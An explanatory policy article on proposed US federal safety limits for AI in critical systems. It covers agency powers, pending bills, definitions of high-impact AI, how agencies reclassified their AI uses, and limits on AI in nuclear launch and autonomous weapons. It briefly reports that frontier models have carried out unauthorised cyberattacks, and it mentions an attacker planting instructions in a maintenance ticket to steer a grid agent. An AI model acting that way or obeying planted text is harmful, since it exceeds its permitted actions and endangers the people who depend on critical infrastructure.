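# Proposed Federal Safety Limits and Measures for AI in High-Stakes Systems

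## How AI in critical systems is governed today

Federal safety limits for artificial intelligence (AI) in high-stakes systems are legal requirements for AI used where a failure can kill or injure people, cut off an essential service or seriously violate a person's rights. Such systems are found in power grids, hospitals, aircraft, banks and benefit offices. Some proposed limits would ban certain uses. Others would restrict what AI may do on its own, keep a person in charge, require a working off-switch, set numerical safety targets, or require approval before use and accident reports afterwards. Agencies that Congress created to regulate drugs, aircraft, cars and reactors already impose some of these limits, but the United States has no general federal statute on AI safety. As of December 2026, several competing bills would create one, and the current Congress has only weeks left in session.

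Much of the existing law concerns critical infrastructure, which a federal statute (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)) defines as systems so vital that their loss would damage national security, the economy or public health and safety. High-stakes systems are a wider class that also includes, for example, an algorithm that wrongly ends one disabled person's home care.

### How AI gets into a critical system

Suppose a utility wants to hold the voltage steady on part of its grid. A vendor builds a controller by training a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) on years of readings. Every few seconds, the controller reads voltages and loads and outputs one number, the setting for a transformer or a battery. It can do nothing else, because its output goes only to that device. The utility receives the controller as a piece of equipment, and its engineers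 can put an ordinary limiter after it that rejects any setting outside a fixed range.

A hospital buys a diagnostic tool through its purchasing office. The software examines CT scans of the head, estimates the chance of bleeding, and flags suspicious scans by moving them to the top of the radiologist's queue. Like the grid controller, it has one kind of input and one kind of output, but it causes harm differently because a doctor stands between the software and the patient. Patients get hurt when the tool misses a bleed and the scan waits for hours, or when a tired doctor assumes that an unflagged scan is clear.

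The third case is a general-purpose agent in the utility's control room. The utility buys access to a large language model, which its developer trained on an enormous range of text to handle almost any request, and connects it to the alarm log, the maintenance records and the procedure library. In the first month, the model summarises the night's alarms. The summaries are good, so someone lets it draft switching orders, the instructions operators follow to open and close breakers. The drafts are good too, and a year later someone connects the model to the system that sends the orders, giving the utility an AI grid controller it never decided to buy.

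The narrow component and the general model with tools differ in ways that matter to a regulator. The wiring fixes what the narrow component can do, and engineers can test that component on data that resemble its working conditions. A general model with tools, or agent, can do whatever its tools permit, and its behaviour depends on the text it reads, which may include a line an attacker planted in a maintenance ticket. The developer can replace the underlying model with a newer one under the same contract, and may not know that a control room is among its customers. The models have changed quickly. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier people knew AI mainly as a help with research and pictures, whereas frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) now solve long, multistep problems independently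 and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

### What Washington can use, and whom it binds

The federal government has six main instruments for governing AI: statutes, agency regulations, executive orders, White House memoranda, procurement conditions and voluntary standards. Only statutes and agency regulations can bind a private firm without its consent.

A statute is an act of Congress that can impose fines or prison terms and create or enlarge an agency. Congress usually leaves the detail to an agency, which writes regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. The agency can regulate only what its statute covers. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what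 an unclear statute means and no longer defer to the agency's reading. An agency that reads a 1970s law broadly to regulate AI agents therefore runs a real risk of losing in court.

An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch, and it reaches private firms only where a statute already grants the power it invokes. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows how briefly such orders may last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the subject of Trump's own June 2026 order as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". That order is part of a policy that favours voluntary standards.

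White House memoranda also apply only to federal agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the budget office sets minimum practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It applies to a veterans' hospital run by the federal government but not to a private hospital that uses the same diagnostic tool.

Procurement conditions are contract terms, so they bind only firms that choose to sell to the government. They may still benefit other customers, because a vendor that has built a safer version of its product for one large customer has some reason to sell it to everyone.

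The best-known voluntary standard for AI is the Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Voluntary standards are not legally binding on their own, but an agency can copy one into a regulation, a contract can cite it, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the electricity grid's voluntary reliability standards mandatory, after the August 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

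### Which agency covers what

A sector regulator is a federal agency responsible for one field. Each has its own statute and practices. Some inspect products before anyone may use them, while others act only after something goes wrong.

| Body | What it controls | Main lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including much diagnostic software | Review of most higher-risk devices before sale |
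| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft, airlines, pilots and air traffic | Certification before flight |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Safety of motor vehicles and their equipment | Standards to which makers certify themselves; recalls |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Civil reactors and nuclear materials | Licences, and approval of significant changes to a plant |
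| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Reliability of the high-voltage grid | Mandatory standards that NERC writes and FERC approves |
| Bank regulators (Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC) | Soundness of banks, including the models they rely on | Examination and supervisory orders |
| Defense Department | Its own weapons, networks and contractors | Internal directives and contract terms |
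| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Security of civilian federal networks; support to infrastructure owners | Orders to civilian agencies; mostly advice to private firms |

These powers apply to particular equipment and industries, so they cover AI through whatever it is part of. The rules are clearest for the head-scan tool. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's authority, but the agency still regulates software that analyses medical images, so the vendor needs FDA clearance before selling the tool.

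Regulation of the voltage controller is less settled. If it works on the high-voltage grid, NERC's standards apply to the utility that runs it but not to the vendor that trained the neural network. If it sits on the local lines that feed a neighbourhood, federal reliability law does not cover it, and a state utility commission regulates it instead.

The gap is even wider for the control-room agent. NERC's standards cover the utility's cybersecurity and the certification of its human operators, and both affect how the utility may use an agent. The company that built the model has no obligations to NERC. An accident could begin with a model update that no grid regulator had the power to examine.

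### Rules before harm and liability after it

Everything in the table's last column except some recalls is an advance rule, meaning a requirement that applies before any harm has occurred. The alternative is liability, which lets a firm act as it likes but makes it pay if someone gets hurt. In the United States, liability for dangerous products comes mostly from state law. It already applies to AI, though courts have had little time to work out how.

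Liability is attractive for a new technology because the government does not need to know which precautions work. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself, and to spend on safety as long as a dollar of precaution saves more than a dollar of expected damages. But damages cannot undo deaths, and the incentive weakens when a firm cannot pay in full. A vendor with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether its controller causes $10 million of damage or $5 billion, so damage beyond $10 million does not affect its choices. Liability also requires a plaintiff who can prove the cause, which is hard when a utility, an integrator and a model developer all contributed to the accident.

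Advance rules address those weaknesses, but they require the regulator to know beforehand what to ask for. Most sectors use both advance rules and liability. For example, a patient may still sue the maker of a device that the FDA has cleared, though federal law blocks many such suits over the highest-risk devices. The choice is therefore mostly about how much to rely on each approach, and the bills in Congress differ sharply on this.

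### The bills

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of pending bills as of 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent. Each bill in the table below had the status "introduced", meaning neither chamber had passed it.

| Bill | Sponsors | Purpose | Kind |
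| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Federal oversight of frontier models and their developers | Advance rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A duty to keep the technical means of stopping an AI system | Advance rule |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Moran (R) | Reports to the Commerce Department on dangerous events | Advance rule |
| Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act | Rep. Conaway (D) | A doctor's review before Medicare Advantage plans deny care on an AI's output | Advance rule |
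| Right to Override Act | Sen. Markey (D) | Protection for clinicians who overrule AI | Advance rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Rep. Obernolte (R), Sen. Grassley (R) | Protection for staff who report AI dangers | Advance rule |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Rep. Clarke (D), Sen. Markey (D) | Protection from discriminatory algorithms, with a right to sue | Both |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D), Sen. Sanders (I) | A halt to building AI data centres until Congress requires, among other things, federal approval of AI products | Advance rule |
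| AI LEAD Act | Sens. Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | A federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm | Liability |
| RISE Act | Sen. Lummis (R) | Immunity from civil suits for developers that meet set conditions | Shield from liability |

Of the last two bills, the one from Senators Durbin and Hawley would make it easier to recover damages from an AI company, while Senator Lummis's would make it harder if the company acts as the bill specifies.

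Outside health care, the table has little on the systems this section began with. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". Its coverage depends on thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A small vendor's voltage controller would fall far below them. The bill could cover the developer of the model inside the control-room agent, but it addresses catastrophic risk from the model, not a utility's decision to let that model send switching orders. So even if the bill passed, much of the responsibility for high-stakes systems would stay with the sector regulators.

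### The Senate talks

The proposal most likely to become law in 2026 was a bipartisan Senate bill that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far it should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

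The negotiators considered some strong measures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, listed a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption, which is the displacement of state law by federal law. In liability law, a duty of care requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, or pay for the harm. Under the Senate version, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof of those steps before any injury occurred, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The rule itself would specify very little, so a good deal would depend on who held the office.

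By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the period between an election and the new Congress. A markup is the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The talks had produced no law by early December.

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has said that he is working on an AI bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 7 October that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is not involved in negotiating it. She published her own plan that day, a set of six principles without legislative text. Under the plan, NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside experts would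 test the models continuously. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. This would be a large change for NIST, whose current AI framework is voluntary. Earlier in the year, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by the Republican Todd Young (S. 3952) that would have kept testing standards voluntary.

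Two parts of Cantwell's framework relate more closely to high-stakes systems. One concerns human oversight of AI in "consequential decisions", and the other would have the federal government help states and localities defend critical infrastructure and essential services against AI-powered cyberattacks. A committee aide told Roll Call that the framework might become more than one bill, and that the penalties, civil or criminal, had not been decided.

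### The next Congress

*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that the November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Any bill in the table above that has not become law lapses when the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce theirs. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so by spring her unwritten bill may matter more than the draft Cruz spent the autumn on.

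AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". In the letter (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026), he proposes a select committee on AI and asks for a "day-one plan" that includes outside evaluation of AI systems. According to Giella, Van Hollen replied with a proposal to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two House Democrats and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching a caucus on AI safety, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

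Public support on that scale does not guarantee legislation. The Trump administration has a hands-off policy on AI, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects it to put up stiff opposition. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold at most 56 Senate seats. Ending a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can stop most bills, takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any general AI safety statute before 2029 will therefore need Republican votes in the Senate, and either President Trump's consent or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

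## Which systems count as high-stakes

Lawmakers and officials have defined high-stakes AI systems in four ways: by what people use the AI for, the sector it is used in, the size of the underlying model, and what the model can do. A definition that is too narrow leaves dangerous systems out of even a strict federal rule, while one that is too broad makes inspectors spend time on harmless systems.

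### Boundaries by use and by sector

The White House budget office classifies AI by how it is used. Its director, Russell Vought, set out the term "high-impact AI" in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to housing, credit or jobs, critical government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The wording "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an official who weighs an AI's score alongside other documents may still be relying on it in this sense. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

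Vought lists fifteen kinds of use that count as high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise, so that agencies don't have to argue every case from scratch. They include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, patient diagnosis and treatment, risk assessments in law enforcement, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and federal hiring. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. But the list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that the list never applied to its tool.

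A program that learns from data can qualify however small it is, but the definition of AI excludes software that follows only hand-written rules. The memorandum's biggest gap is that it binds only federal agencies and does not cover even their national security systems.

In November 2023, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, both central to this year's Senate talks, proposed defining high-stakes systems mainly by sector. Their *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) defined a "critical-impact" system as one that makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on criminal justice, the collection of biometric data without consent, or the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure. The bill would have put such systems under a certification scheme, but it lapsed with that Congress.

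A system in one of those fields falls under S. 3312 only if it also poses a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or safety, which the bill defines as a risk to individuals that is severe, intense, "high-probability" and long-lasting. Suppose a grid controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of blacking out a city for six hours. The harm would be severe but neither probable nor long-lasting, so the utility could argue that the bill does not apply. Many of the infrastructure accidents that people most want to prevent are also severe but rare.

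S. 3312 also has a "high-impact" category, which differs from Vought's. It covers only systems that developers built specifically to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. If a landlord asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank tenants, the chatbot falls outside the category.

### Boundaries by size and by capability

The usual measure of a model's size is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's law on frontier models, as reproduced by CounselStack, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the pieces of data it learns from, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments of text needs about 10²⁶ operations. A breaker controller with a million parameters trained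 on a billion readings needs about 6 × 10¹⁵, less than a ten-billionth as many.

California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The law also distinguishes "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A similar bill in Congress, S. 2938, also counts training operations and treats an open-source release as a form of deployment, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

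The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations comes within reach of more developers. The bill's threshold has the opposite problem, because $100 million buys more operations each year and systems can therefore use more computing power before they are covered. The bill addresses this by having the Homeland Security secretary revise the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and annually after that.

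These lawmakers use a model's size mainly as a proxy for what it can do. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is an attempt to define the capability directly. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Size alone would not qualify a model, but a small one that became good at breaking into control systems would count.

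Nobody can tell from the definition alone which models it covers. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would have to develop tests for deciding which capabilities count. Warner's bill gives the board up to 120 days to hold its first meeting but has NIST open a register of frontier models within 90 days, so developers could have to register before the tests exist. The words "could be modified" make it even harder to tell which models are covered, especially open-weight ones. Anyone can download and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer would have to predict what other people might turn it into.

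### Five cases

The table applies each definition to five systems. It applies M-25-21's test as if it covered everyone. The sector column uses S. 3312's critical-impact category. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court or agency has ruled on these cases.

| System | Use (M-25-21) | Sector (S. 3312) | Size (operations, or cost and revenue) | Capability (Warner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
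| Small model that trips grid breakers | Yes | Only if the risk is "high-probability" | No | Probably not |
| Frontier chatbot that drafts hospital discharge notes | Depends how far doctors rely on the draft | No | Yes, through its developer | Probably, through its developer |
| Open-weight agent that schedules maintenance at a water plant | Depends whether a missed job could endanger people | Doubtful, as scheduling may not be "direct" operation | Depends on its training; the revenue test probably excludes it | Possibly, if retraining could make it dangerous |
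| Score that decides eligibility for benefits | Yes, if caseworkers rely on it | No | No | No |
| Frontier model used only for marketing | No | No | Yes, if its developer sells access | Probably |

The size and capability columns leave out the breaker controller and the benefits score, the two systems closest to hurting someone directly. S. 3312 might cover the benefits score under its separate high-impact category if the benefit is health coverage, but that category does not mention food assistance.

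In the discharge notes example, a size threshold covers the chatbot, but the duties go to its developer, who may never see a patient's record. Requiring the developer to be able to shut the model down would not prevent a note from leaving out a blood thinner. The FRONTIER Act uses an even higher threshold, defining catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Bad discharge notes would hurt patients one at a time in separate hospitals, and it might take years for anyone to connect the cases.

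A law about dangerous models has good reason to cover the marketing model, because a thief or another customer could use the same model to attack a water plant. Covering it would be wasteful if the law were about high-stakes uses. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer their technology to others, so it would not cover a retailer that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and kept it in-house to write advertisements.

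Defining high-stakes systems by sector alone would cover many systems needlessly, such as a program that plans menus for a power company's canteen. S. 3312 avoids this with the word "direct", but that word makes it unclear whether the bill covers an AI agent that schedules maintenance at a water plant. If the agent keeps postponing work on a chlorine pump, the result can be as bad as if it had sent the pump a wrong command.

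Representative Latta of Ohio proposed a broader definition in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers AI's potential to cause a disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant national impact. It sets no minimum size and would include the breaker controller if the resulting blackout were large enough. But the definition's purpose is to let companies share safety information without breaking antitrust law, and breadth causes few problems when a definition gives permission. If the same words imposed duties, a company would need to know in advance whether its system qualified, and it could not tell from the word "potential."

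Use is the best of the four boundaries for high-stakes systems because harm to people depends on how a system is used. Thresholds on the model are better suited to making developers test for dangers that a hospital or a water plant could not find on its own. The weakness of a use-based boundary is that someone has to judge how much a decision depends on the AI, and that person usually works for the organisation that wants to use it. The federal government has applied a use-based boundary to its own AI since 2025.

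### What the high-impact label requires

Under M-25-21, an agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in ways that reflect real conditions. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can query the service and study its answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on people's rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
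3. Monitor the system after deployment for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

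The requirements have exceptions. An agency can run a system as a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot, but it must still follow the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Vought requires the chief AI officer to make this decision personally, report it to the budget office within 30 days, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

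Deciding that a use is not high-impact takes less work than issuing a waiver. An official writes to the chief AI officer, who passes the determination to the budget office only on request, and none of the seven practices then applies. The agency is supposed to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, as it must for waivers. An official who wants to keep a tool running with the least paperwork would therefore reclassify it. The numbers are consistent with this. Waivers have been rare, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not".

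### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a federal technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the situation at 15 of them.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, having paused or ended uses that fell short; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
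| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported guardrails for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
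| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not respond |

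FedScoop describes one waiver, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool did not need a waiver because the Energy Department did not classify it as high-impact.

The agencies reported these results themselves. A completed field shows only that someone filled it in, and in NASA's case a spokesperson's account went beyond what the agency's own records showed. The starting point was also low. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the 2025 inventories, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards.

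Some of the agencies that missed the date have a great deal of power over individuals. In January, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported on Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents have used since May 2025 to identify people by face or fingerprint. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished the impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeal process.

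Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July with most of the missing information filled in, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some strange changes. Customs and Border Protection took the high-impact label off a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond.

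### Correction or avoidance

A sensible agency would reclassify some systems. The Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge, for example, are general office software, and it is hard to name a decision that rests on them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with the Biden administration's risk labels kept an equivalent label under Trump. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded 8. They relied on the principal-basis test for over half the downgrades. Brookings notes that the earlier requirement covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so the change in wording may explain some of the downgrades.

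Other cases are harder to defend. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, while Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its uses that way and Justice 36%. Differences in the agencies' work may explain some of the gap, but health is on Vought's list. One of the department's tools handles reports about the safety of children released from its care. The 2024 entry described the tool as recommending which reports to deal with first. A very similar entry for 2025 leaves that out and describes the tool as extracting data. The lower label may be right if the software no longer ranks the reports. If it still ranks them, only the description has changed, and the AI could still cause a child's case to be dealt with last.

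The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has made the fullest argument that agencies were applying the high-impact label too widely. In August 2026 it advised them that most AI used in hiring, including tools that help evaluate applicants, is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally a positive step but objected to this part. He said a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will "pretty logically" have a big bearing on who gets the job.

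Anex-Ries's argument is stronger, at least for tools that rank or filter. If software ranks 400 applicants and an official carefully reads only the top 20 files, those 20 get an independent review, but the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 380, and nobody reviews it. In its reading, OPM also assumes that human review works, then uses that assumption to remove the testing and monitoring that might show it does not.

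An agency could use a fairly cheap experiment to settle whether an AI tool affects officials' decisions. It would hide the tool's output from officials in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with those made when the output is visible. Suppose officials agree with the tool 95% of the time when they can see its answer. If they reach the same answer 94% of the time without seeing it, the tool hardly affects the outcome, and the agency can fairly drop the high-impact label. If they reach it only 70% of the time, the tool is changing about a quarter of the decisions. M-25-21 does not require an agency to provide this kind of evidence before it reclassifies a use. Without an experiment, it would help to know whether the software's function changed along with its label, and whether the agency wrote down its reasons before or after the deadline.

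Outside checks can also uncover mistakes, but they are rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Homeland Security did not verify whether it had characterised its AI uses correctly. The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses in April. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. Managers said the model was not high-impact, even though it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and fraud detection is on Vought's list. The agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

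Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would end most arguments over whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, but it would also cover search tools and transcription software, which probably don't need all seven practices. Congress could use the wider test and require less of minor tools. If it instead applied the principal-basis test to private companies, it would also need to provide an outside check, because a utility or a hospital chain has as much reason as an agency to reclassify its AI but has no federal inspector general to dispute the change.

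## Forbidden uses and limits on what AI may do

The most direct way for a law to limit a covered system is to restrict what the AI may do. A ban keeps AI out of a task, however well people supervise it. A cap on authority lets the AI recommend an action, but only a person may carry it out. For example, software may suggest denying a patient treatment, but only a doctor may deny it. An operating envelope lets the AI act alone within numerical bounds on place, speed, size or rate of action. For instance, a utility might let an agent switch up to 20 megawatts an hour at six named substations.

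To enforce a ban, inspectors would look for AI where it is prohibited. A cap would be much harder to check because they would have to find out who really made a decision. An envelope would be the easiest, since they could check a log to see whether the agent exceeded its 20-megawatt limit, but someone would still have to choose that limit.

### Nuclear launch

Congress has not banned AI from launching nuclear weapons, though the idea has had support in both parties since at least 2023. That year, Senator Ed Markey and several House members proposed a bill to withhold federal money from autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without meaningful human control, according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 25 cosponsors for the House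 version, five of them Republicans. The bill was closer to a limit than a ban because it left room for AI under meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which did become law, has softer language. Section 1638 states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Those safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* titles the section a "Sense of Congress", a label for statements of opinion that carry no penalty.

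In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger limit in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. The bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. The omission matters because a president who approves an attack plan also approves its target list, probably with only minutes to read it.

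None of the committee's AI language is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole bill on 8 December, and the House released a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. The final act may therefore treat AI differently from the June draft.

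A ban on AI making launch decisions also doesn't cover the software that warns a president of an attack. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* reads section 1638, which the advocacy group helped develop, as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. But an early-warning model could strongly influence that decision. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the model never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over ten million days it would raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so any one alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. A president who heard only that the model was 99.99% reliable might assume that an alarm was almost certainly real.

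In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and five missiles made little sense as a first strike. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. The United States also uses two physically different kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects. If one AI model merges both data streams before an officer sees them, an error in the model can look like agreement between the sensors. A useful limit would therefore bar the AI from processing at least one of the streams, so that the officer can check its warning against independent data.

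### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, limits autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) uses the same definition.

The directive permits these weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review, such as those that protect a ship from a sudden salvo while an operator watches. The directive also sets a kind of operating envelope. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or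 else stop or get further instructions from the operator. The directive gives no numerical limits because commanders set them for each mission.

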